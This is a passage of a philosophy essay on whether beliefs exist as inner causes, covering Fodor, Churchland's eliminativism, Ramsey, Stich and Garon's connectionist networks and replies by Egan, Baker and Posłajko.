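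They also cite evidence that people are sensitive to logic when they aren't trying to be. When people only have to judge whether "Penguins fly" is believable, they are slower to reject it if it follows from the premises "All birds fly" and "Penguins are birds" than if it doesn't follow from the premises given. This is a fair answer to the claim that quick thinking ignores logic. But a theory that attributes successes in reasoning to the format of thought and failures to another cause needs independent evidence of that cause.

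Roskies and Allen complain that the six-property definition is so loose it is almost empty, and would cover simple maps of features in the visual system. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that such maps appear to have none of the six properties. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because they also say that many, perhaps all, of the properties are unnecessary.

Hartshorne and his co-authors accept that language-like representations are part of the explanation but think we can't understand them separately from the mind's other systems, including neural networks. Schwitzgebel is less conciliatory and says his opponents treat a "cartoon sketch of the mind" as if it were real.

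He may be right about the more detailed versions of Fodor's theory, but the evidence is enough to satisfy the weak version of the mechanism condition. No serious psychologist doubts that people have internal states that carry information about the world and help produce behaviour.

The evidence also gives considerable support to the middling condition drawn from Fodor's list of essential properties. That condition requires states that have contents, cause behaviour and largely obey the generalisations of folk psychology. Kurdi and Dunham's participants learned things about Ibbonif that were true or false of him, and these affected their later responses in much the way their content would suggest. It is less certain that such states largely obey folk psychology's generalisations, given how often Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect ordinary ascriptions to fail.

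A strong condition would require a sentence-like representation to occur whenever someone acts on a belief or desire. The experiments fall well short of showing that this happens. They cover a handful of tasks, and most people's reasons for catching a train or phoning a friend have never been studied in a laboratory. They also provide much more evidence about belief than about desire. *Against dispositionalism* explicitly takes belief as its model and assumes that other attitudes will fit the same pattern.

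So step 5 is false if "the relevant detail" means the detail that the weak condition requires, and close to true if it means the detail that Fodor's theory requires. This gives people some advantage over an unexamined machine like the player's, but less over language models, whose internal states researchers can inspect and change directly.

The evidence about the human mechanism also came long after Aristotle, who attributed beliefs and desires to people without it. If such attributions were justified only when the mechanism was known, people would have had no good reason to think that anyone wanted anything until psychologists began to publish their results, which is hard to believe.

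### Whatever it is that people do

Block considered what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine. He wasn't sure, but he suggested that the word "intelligence" might be anchored to whatever people do. If so, that would explain why Aristotle didn't need to wait for evidence about the human mechanism.

"Water" may work this way. People called the stuff in rivers "water" long before anyone knew its composition. According to a theory associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, the word has always referred to whatever kind of stuff is in rivers, so they were right that rivers contain water even if they were wrong about what water is. If "intelligence" similarly refers to whatever kind of processing people do, people are intelligent no matter what psychologists discover.

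Block accepted that, on this theory, he would have to call his machine intelligent if he became convinced that people worked the same way. He didn't think this weakened his argument, since an atheist can also admit that if he were God, God would exist, without giving up his atheism.

If the meaning of "belief" is fixed in the same way, the argument applies to machines but not to people. The right kind of mechanism is by definition the kind that people have, so Aristotle could correctly say that people have beliefs without knowing anything about that mechanism. But to find out whether a chess computer has beliefs, we would need to know enough about its mechanism and ours to tell whether they are of the same kind. Similarly, before anyone knew what gold was, a jeweller could rightly say that his wedding ring was gold but had no way to tell whether an unfamiliar yellow metal was.

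The theory works less well for "belief" than for "water". Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, describes a dog and a man who both come to the kitchen when they smell sausages. We are inclined to say that both believe there is food there, though they probably store that information in different formats. Block counted his Martians as intelligent despite their unfamiliar mechanisms. If the kind that "belief" refers to is broad enough to include dogs and Martians, it may include some machines too. Nobody knows how broad it is, or whether human thinking belongs to a single kind.

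"Belief" may also be a word like "clock". Sundials and quartz watches are both clocks because of what they do, and someone who had only seen sundials would be wrong to insist that a clock must work by shadows. If so, people have no special status as the original examples of believers, and both people and machines must do what belief requires to count as having beliefs.

Anchoring "belief" to people would guarantee that the word applies to something in us, but not that this thing has a content and causes behaviour as folk psychology says. Intentional realism would therefore still depend on the experiments. Block also thought that anchoring is limited by the minimal description that anything must meet for a word to apply to it. We might discover that tigers are automata, for example, but not that they are ideas. He thought that his look-up machine fails the minimal description of intelligence.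 "Belief" presumably has a minimal description too, which people would have to meet to have beliefs.

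## Whether a wrong mechanism would show that there are no beliefs

Aristotle may have had good reason to ascribe beliefs to his friends, but he could still have been wrong. Suppose an ascription is true only when internal states of the right kind produce the behaviour. If neuroscientists discovered that nobody's brain contains such states, as they might one day, every claim that a person believes or wants something would be false. That discovery would refute intentional realism, whereas ignorance of the mechanism can at most leave it in doubt.

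Fodor thought that if there turned out to be no beliefs or desires, it might be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, quote his remark and give an example of what would be lost. Historians ask whether Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. If nobody wants or thinks anything, both explanations are false.

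### Churchland's case against folk psychology

An eliminativist about something holds that it doesn't exist. Nearly everyone is now an eliminativist about witches, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* describes David Hume as arguably an eliminativist about the self. Churchland (1981) took this view of beliefs and desires in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. He argued that folk psychology is a radically false theory, and that neuroscientists will eventually replace it rather than explain it in their own terms.

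He called it a theory because it contains rough laws that people rely on, such as the law that anyone who fears something wants it not to happen. People complete "fears that …" with a proposition, much as physicists complete "has a mass of … kilograms" with a number and state laws that relate such numbers.

This also gave Churchland an account of how people know each other's minds. When Ruth says that her neighbour wants milk, she is offering a hypothesis to explain his behaviour, and it is credible to the extent that it does so better than its rivals. She doesn't have to look inside his head or generalise from her own case. This counts against step 4 of the argument, since the player's remark about the sealed computer could be well supported in the same way. But a well-supported hypothesis can still be false, and Churchland had three reasons to expect that this one was.

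He complained that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, differences in intelligence or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It describes learning as storing beliefs, he argued, but infants first have to learn how to form and store them. He also complained that it has hardly improved since Sophocles, and that people apply it to fewer things than they did when they thought the wind and the sea could be angry. He thought it also fits badly with biology and neuroscience.

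Most of this shows that folk psychology is incomplete, not that it is false. A street map that leaves out the sewers can still be accurate. Churchland himself conceded that the explanatory failures show only that the theory is superficial, not yet that it is false. The lack of progress would be more worrying if ordinary people were trying to improve the theory, as scientists try to improve theirs.

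Stich and Ravenscroft break eliminativism into four claims:

1. "Belief" and "desire" are terms of an everyday theory, folk psychology.
2. That theory is seriously mistaken.
3. A mature science of the mind will not refer to beliefs and desires.
4. There are no beliefs or desires.

They point out that eliminativists are often unclear about how these claims are connected. Claim 4 supports claim 3, but it is much less obvious how claim 2 or claim 3 would support claim 4. No mature science refers to comfortable chairs either, yet comfortable chairs exist.

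They also found claim 1 ambiguous. "Folk psychology" may mean the platitudes about minds that people agree with, or whatever is in their heads that lets them predict one another. If people predict a friend's behaviour by imagining themselves in her place, folk psychology in the second sense might contain no statements about minds, and so nothing that could be false. But people who predict this way still make statements about minds, such as "She wants to go home", and those may be false.

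### The requirement that beliefs be separate

Churchland's complaints are very general. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, described a particular mechanism that they thought would rule out beliefs. They argued that common sense is committed to *propositional modularity*, the view that beliefs and desires have meanings, are functionally separate from one another, and individually help to cause other attitudes and behaviour.

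To illustrate separateness, they imagine that Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else. (He must also have lost a few closely related beliefs, such as that his keys are somewhere cold.)

Their best example is about Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about whether he inferred it from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. If he used only the one about the train, his belief about the hotel played no part in the inference, though he may have held it for weeks.

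Many older models of memory meet these demands. In one kind, each stored proposition has its own node in a diagram. A researcher can delete one node without changing the others, and can check whether a search for an answer ever reached the node for "cats have paws".

### Sixteen sentences in one small network

Ramsey and colleagues then built a *connectionist* network that seems not to meet them. Such networks consist of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection multiplies the number it carries by a weight, and each unit after the input layer adds up what it receives, plus a constant called its bias. Language models are vastly larger networks of this general kind.

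Their Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. They coded each sentence as 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for what it has, so that "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on 16 sentences until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

| Animal | Trained as true | Trained as false |
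|---|---|---|
| Dogs | fur, paws, fleas, legs | scales, fins |
| Cats | fur, paws, fleas | gills, fins |
| Fish | scales, fins, gills | legs, fleas |

The network also classified two new sentences correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

A fully connected network of this size stores all its information in 73 numbers, 68 weights and five biases. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight input units, and the others contribute nothing because they are at zero, so 41 of the 73 numbers affect the answer. "Dogs have paws" also uses 41 numbers, and 33 of them are the same. No weight is used only for "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular sentence played a part in the network's answer.

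They trained a second network, Network B, on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In the older kind of model, adding this sentence would have meant adding a node. But Network B differed from Network A in many places, and none of the differences corresponded in any obvious way to the extra sentence.

They also compared the two networks. By common sense, people who believe that dogs have fur are alike in a way that supports generalisations about them. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists. But these networks have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe, so they concluded that a connectionist can't count the networks as a scientific kind.

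The argument applies only to networks that spread their information widely and whose hidden units don't individually stand for anything. The network must also model thinking itself. If it only described how brain cells carry out a more conventional program, that program could contain a separate state for each belief.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded only that if networks of this kind give the best account of human memory, there are no beliefs. They offered no argument that the networks do give the best account, and said it was too early to tell. They also pointed out that Fodor could reverse the argument, since someone who is sure that people have beliefs can conclude that human memory doesn't work this way. The evidence about how people reason gives Fodor some independent support.

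### Why prediction is not the issue

Someone who treats Network A as believing that dogs have fur will expect it to classify "Dogs have fur" as true, and it does. Clouseau will accuse the butler whether he reasoned from the hotel or the train. So folk psychology could still make successful predictions even if human memory worked like Network A.

A wrong mechanism would undermine explanations that single out one belief as the cause. If someone says that Clouseau suspected the butler because he believed the train was out of service, and not because of what he believed about the hotel, she is choosing between two possible causes. In a brain like Network A, apparently nothing would make her choice right or wrong. The argument therefore has little force against Dennett, for whom beliefs are patterns that make behaviour predictable. It is aimed at realists such as Fodor, who hold that individual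 beliefs are causes.

### Finding the beliefs at a higher level

Such a realist concedes least by replying that networks do contain separate beliefs, but in a form that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can delete that sentence without affecting the rest. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that a hidden arrangement of this kind would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one.

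Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, reports that Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel built a very simple network in which a single representation could be added or removed, even though the network stored it in a distributed way.

Network B may be another example. In the code that Ramsey and colleagues chose, two input units are on for "Fish have eggs" and for none of the other 16 sentences. By changing only the eight weights that connect those two units to the hidden layer, a researcher could give the hidden units the same activity that they have for a false sentence such as "Fish have legs". The network would then reject "Fish have eggs" and classify the other 16 exactly as before. This is partly an accident of the code, and there is no such shortcut for "Dogs have fur". But it shows that a network can lose one item of information without losing the others, even if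 its designers can't say where that item is stored.

The Clouseau example requires that a belief can be used separately, not just lost separately. One suggestion is that a belief is the pattern of activity across the hidden units. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern 21, 75, 73, 12, and other sentences produce other patterns. Ramsey and colleagues objected that these patterns disappear when the input does, whereas most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. The network's disposition to produce a pattern does last, but they argued that such dispositions are inseparable, so one can't be active while another is idle.

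Egan answers that dormant and active beliefs needn't have the same explanation. A connectionist can treat a dormant belief as a disposition, as Fodor does, and an active one as a pattern.

This reply works better for a network that takes several steps to reach its answer. Such a network could produce the pattern for "the train is out of service" before it reached the conclusion about the butler, without producing the one for "the hotel is closed". Network A can't do this because it answers in a single pass. Researchers tested for such intermediate steps in a language model by replacing the pattern for one concept, and the model's answer changed. So a realist who gives this reply can still hold that individual beliefs are causes, but only if human brains turn out to have the right patterns.

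### Asking less of the mechanism

Egan's main reply doesn't depend on finding them. She accepts that people think of beliefs as internal states with contents and effects, but argues that they have no shared view about what those states are made of or how they work. Children can ascribe beliefs competently by the age of six or seven, and there is no evidence that they have any opinion about whether a belief must have its own separate part of the brain. Adults who think the mind is a kind of soul-stuff ascribe much the same beliefs to their friends as materialists do. If she is right, Network A doesn't conflict with any common-sense assumption.

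She also thinks Ramsey and colleagues are wrong to infer that a representation has no effects because it has no separate location. Causes described by one science often have no neat counterpart in a more basic one. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, but biochemists can describe that mutation exactly, so interest rates are a better example. A rise in interest rates can bring down house prices, though physics has no concept of an interest rate.

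Egan still requires that a believer's own internal states produce its behaviour. Like Peacocke, she imagines a human-looking body that someone else operates by remote control, and she denies that it has beliefs. In support, she says that a court wouldn't convict a man of murder if he killed someone under hypnosis. She thinks successful prediction is compelling evidence of beliefs, but a discovery about the mechanism could overturn it. She therefore accepts a weak version of step 1 and rejects step 4.

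Egan's reply makes it hard to say which belief led Clouseau to suspect the butler. Asking what he would have done without each belief doesn't settle the matter, because he would have suspected the butler either way. If he hadn't known about the train, he would have relied on the hotel, and if he hadn't known about the hotel, he would have relied on the train. Egan grants that common sense expects there to be an answer, but she doesn't explain what would make it true if nothing in Clouseau's head distinguishes the two possibilities. A realist could accept that there is sometimes no fact about which of two good reasons moved someone. That seems a small concession, especially since people are poor at identifying the causes of their own choices.

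George Graham and Terence Horgan, whom Egan counts among the defenders of a similar view, hold that the commitments of folk psychology are too modest for a finding like this to refute them. Their view is appealing because, if neuroscientists announced that human memory works like Network A, hardly anyone would stop saying that Henry has forgotten where his keys are.

But people also still say that the sun rises, so how they talk doesn't establish what is literally true. And if the commitments are very modest, the player's remark about her chess computer could be true just as easily, as it could on McCarthy's definition.

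### Beliefs that are not in the brain

Lynne Rudder Baker rejected Fodor and Churchland's shared assumption that beliefs, if there are any, are states of the brain. According to her *practical realism*, a belief is a state of a whole person. Whether Ruth believes that it is raining depends on what she would do, say and think in various circumstances. She needs a brain for this, but no part of her brain has to be the belief, just as a person can be in debt without any part of her body being the debt.

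If Baker is right, failing to find beliefs in the brain would not show that there are none. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, uses arguments from Baker and Dennett to reject Fodor's view. She suggests that everyday talk about beliefs is an explanatory practice, not a theory, and that the causation it involves is distinct from physical causation.

This reply creates the most difficulty for a realist who wants beliefs to be causes. Nerve impulses make Ruth's arm reach for the umbrella, and she would reach for it whether or not anyone described her as a believer. Baker can reply that a debt can cause a woman to sell her house, even though debts don't appear in brain scans. But a debt affects what a woman does only because she knows about it, or because someone else does and acts on it. The comparison therefore relies on what we wanted to understand, which is how a belief affects what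 someone does.

### Planets, whales and phlogiston

Even if all these replies fail and common sense is badly wrong about what beliefs are like, it doesn't follow that there are none. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets they studied existed. People once called whales fish, and zoologists corrected them without denying that there are whales. Phlogiston was different. Chemists thought that burning things gave it off, but they concluded that it didn't exist after Antoine Lavoisier explained burning by oxygen.

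Ramsey and colleagues knew of no general rule for telling these cases apart. They proposed asking whether anything in the new theory could plausibly be what the old theory described, and they admitted that the answer is a judgement call.

At best, Ramsey and colleagues show that common sense *describes* beliefs as separate inner causes. Step 1 requires the stronger claim that nothing could be a belief unless the right kind of internal states produced the behaviour. People once described whales as fish, but an animal never had to be a fish to be a whale.

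Some philosophers hoped that a theory of *reference*, the relation between a word and what it stands for, would settle the matter. According to description theories, a theoretical term refers to whatever has most of the properties that the theory assigns to it. If folk psychology is radically mistaken, nothing has most of those properties, so "belief" refers to nothing. According to causal-historical theories, "belief" can refer to something that people are badly mistaken about, as "water" can in Kripke and Putnam's account. William Lycan leaned towards this kind of theory and expected "belief" to refer to some information-bearing inner state, which might have only a few of the properties that common sense gives it. Ramsey and colleagues objected that on such a liberal view, phlogiston may exist, because it could turn out to be oxygen.

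By the late 1990s, Stich had come to doubt that either side could win this way. In *The Flight to Reference*, Bishop and Stich (1998) set out the two arguments step by step and found the same gap in both. To get from a conclusion about the word "belief" to one about beliefs, each side needs the principle that something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it. The description theory and the causal-historical theory pick out different relations between words and things, and at most one of those relations can satisfy this principle. Each side therefore has to show that its own relation does, even though the principle looks trivial, and Bishop and Stich knew of nobody who had tried.

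Bishop and Stich seem right that we can't use a theory of reference to decide whether beliefs exist unless we already have some other way to decide what exists. We could test theories of reference against settled cases, since a good theory should imply that "planet" refers to something and "phlogiston" doesn't. But we know that planets exist from astronomy, not from a theory of reference. And two theories could give the same results for every settled case but different results for belief.

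### Beliefs that exist but are not real

Krzysztof Posłajko revived the debate with his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), in which he argues that beliefs exist but are not real. He says they exist because we can truly say that someone believes something, just as we can truly say that something is a chair. But he thinks they aren't real, because they don't form a *natural kind*, a class whose members are objectively alike in ways that let us make new and reliable generalisations about them. He also thinks ordinary people treat beliefs as inner causes, so he recommends that they change their concept of belief.

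On his view, it can be true that Ruth believes it is raining even if her brain works like Network A. The truth of the ascription no longer depends on the mechanism, but when we ascribe the belief, we are not naming the kind of cause that Fodor wanted.

*Unreal Beliefs* (2025), a special issue of Studia Semiotyczne on the book, contains ten critical papers and Posłajko's reply. In one of the papers, *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, Zawidzki argues that belief is a natural kind after all. A detective who wants to trick a suspect into incriminating himself has to keep track of what the suspect does and doesn't know. Such plans often work, which would be hard to explain if people who share a belief had nothing important in common.

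Posłajko could insist that a natural kind also needs some mechanism that keeps its typical properties together, and he doubts that cognitive scientists have found one for belief. Zawidzki replies that the mechanism needn't be a computation in the brain, and offers two alternatives. Following Dennett, he suggests that natural selection tends to produce creatures that act sensibly enough for others to predict them by ascribing beliefs. (For a chess computer, he says, the work of its programmers does the same job.)

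His other suggestion draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom. Someone who says that Cleveland is north of Columbus commits herself to Columbus being south of Cleveland, and other people hold her to it. This pressure makes people more consistent and therefore more predictable. It also explains why people needn't withdraw an ascription of belief when someone's behavior conflicts with it. If a man says he believes his team will lose and then bets on it to win, his friends can ask him to explain himself or change his bet. A doctor who suspects an infection, by contrast, can't respond to a negative test by asking the patient to change the result.

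Both suggestions explain why it is useful to ascribe beliefs and why people who share a belief are alike. Neither makes Ruth's belief the cause of her arm's movement. Zawidzki admits that they considerably revise the ordinary concept of belief, but he argues that every coherent theory does. Fodor's theory, for example, treats beliefs as computational states, which is not how most people think of them.

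According to Studia Semiotyczne's summary of another of the papers, Amir Horowitz holds that people who ascribe beliefs are tracking real inner states that produce behaviour, and that this is why their predictions succeed. But he thinks these states have only a logical form, and that people are wrong to think they represent anything. This is close to the syntactic theory that Stich once defended. On Horowitz's view, a real state caused Ruth to fetch her umbrella, but it wasn't about rain and was neither true nor false. He still counts himself a realist about beliefs. Fodor, who took being true or false to be essential to a belief, would presumably have said that Ruth's state, as Horowitz describes it, isn't a belief.
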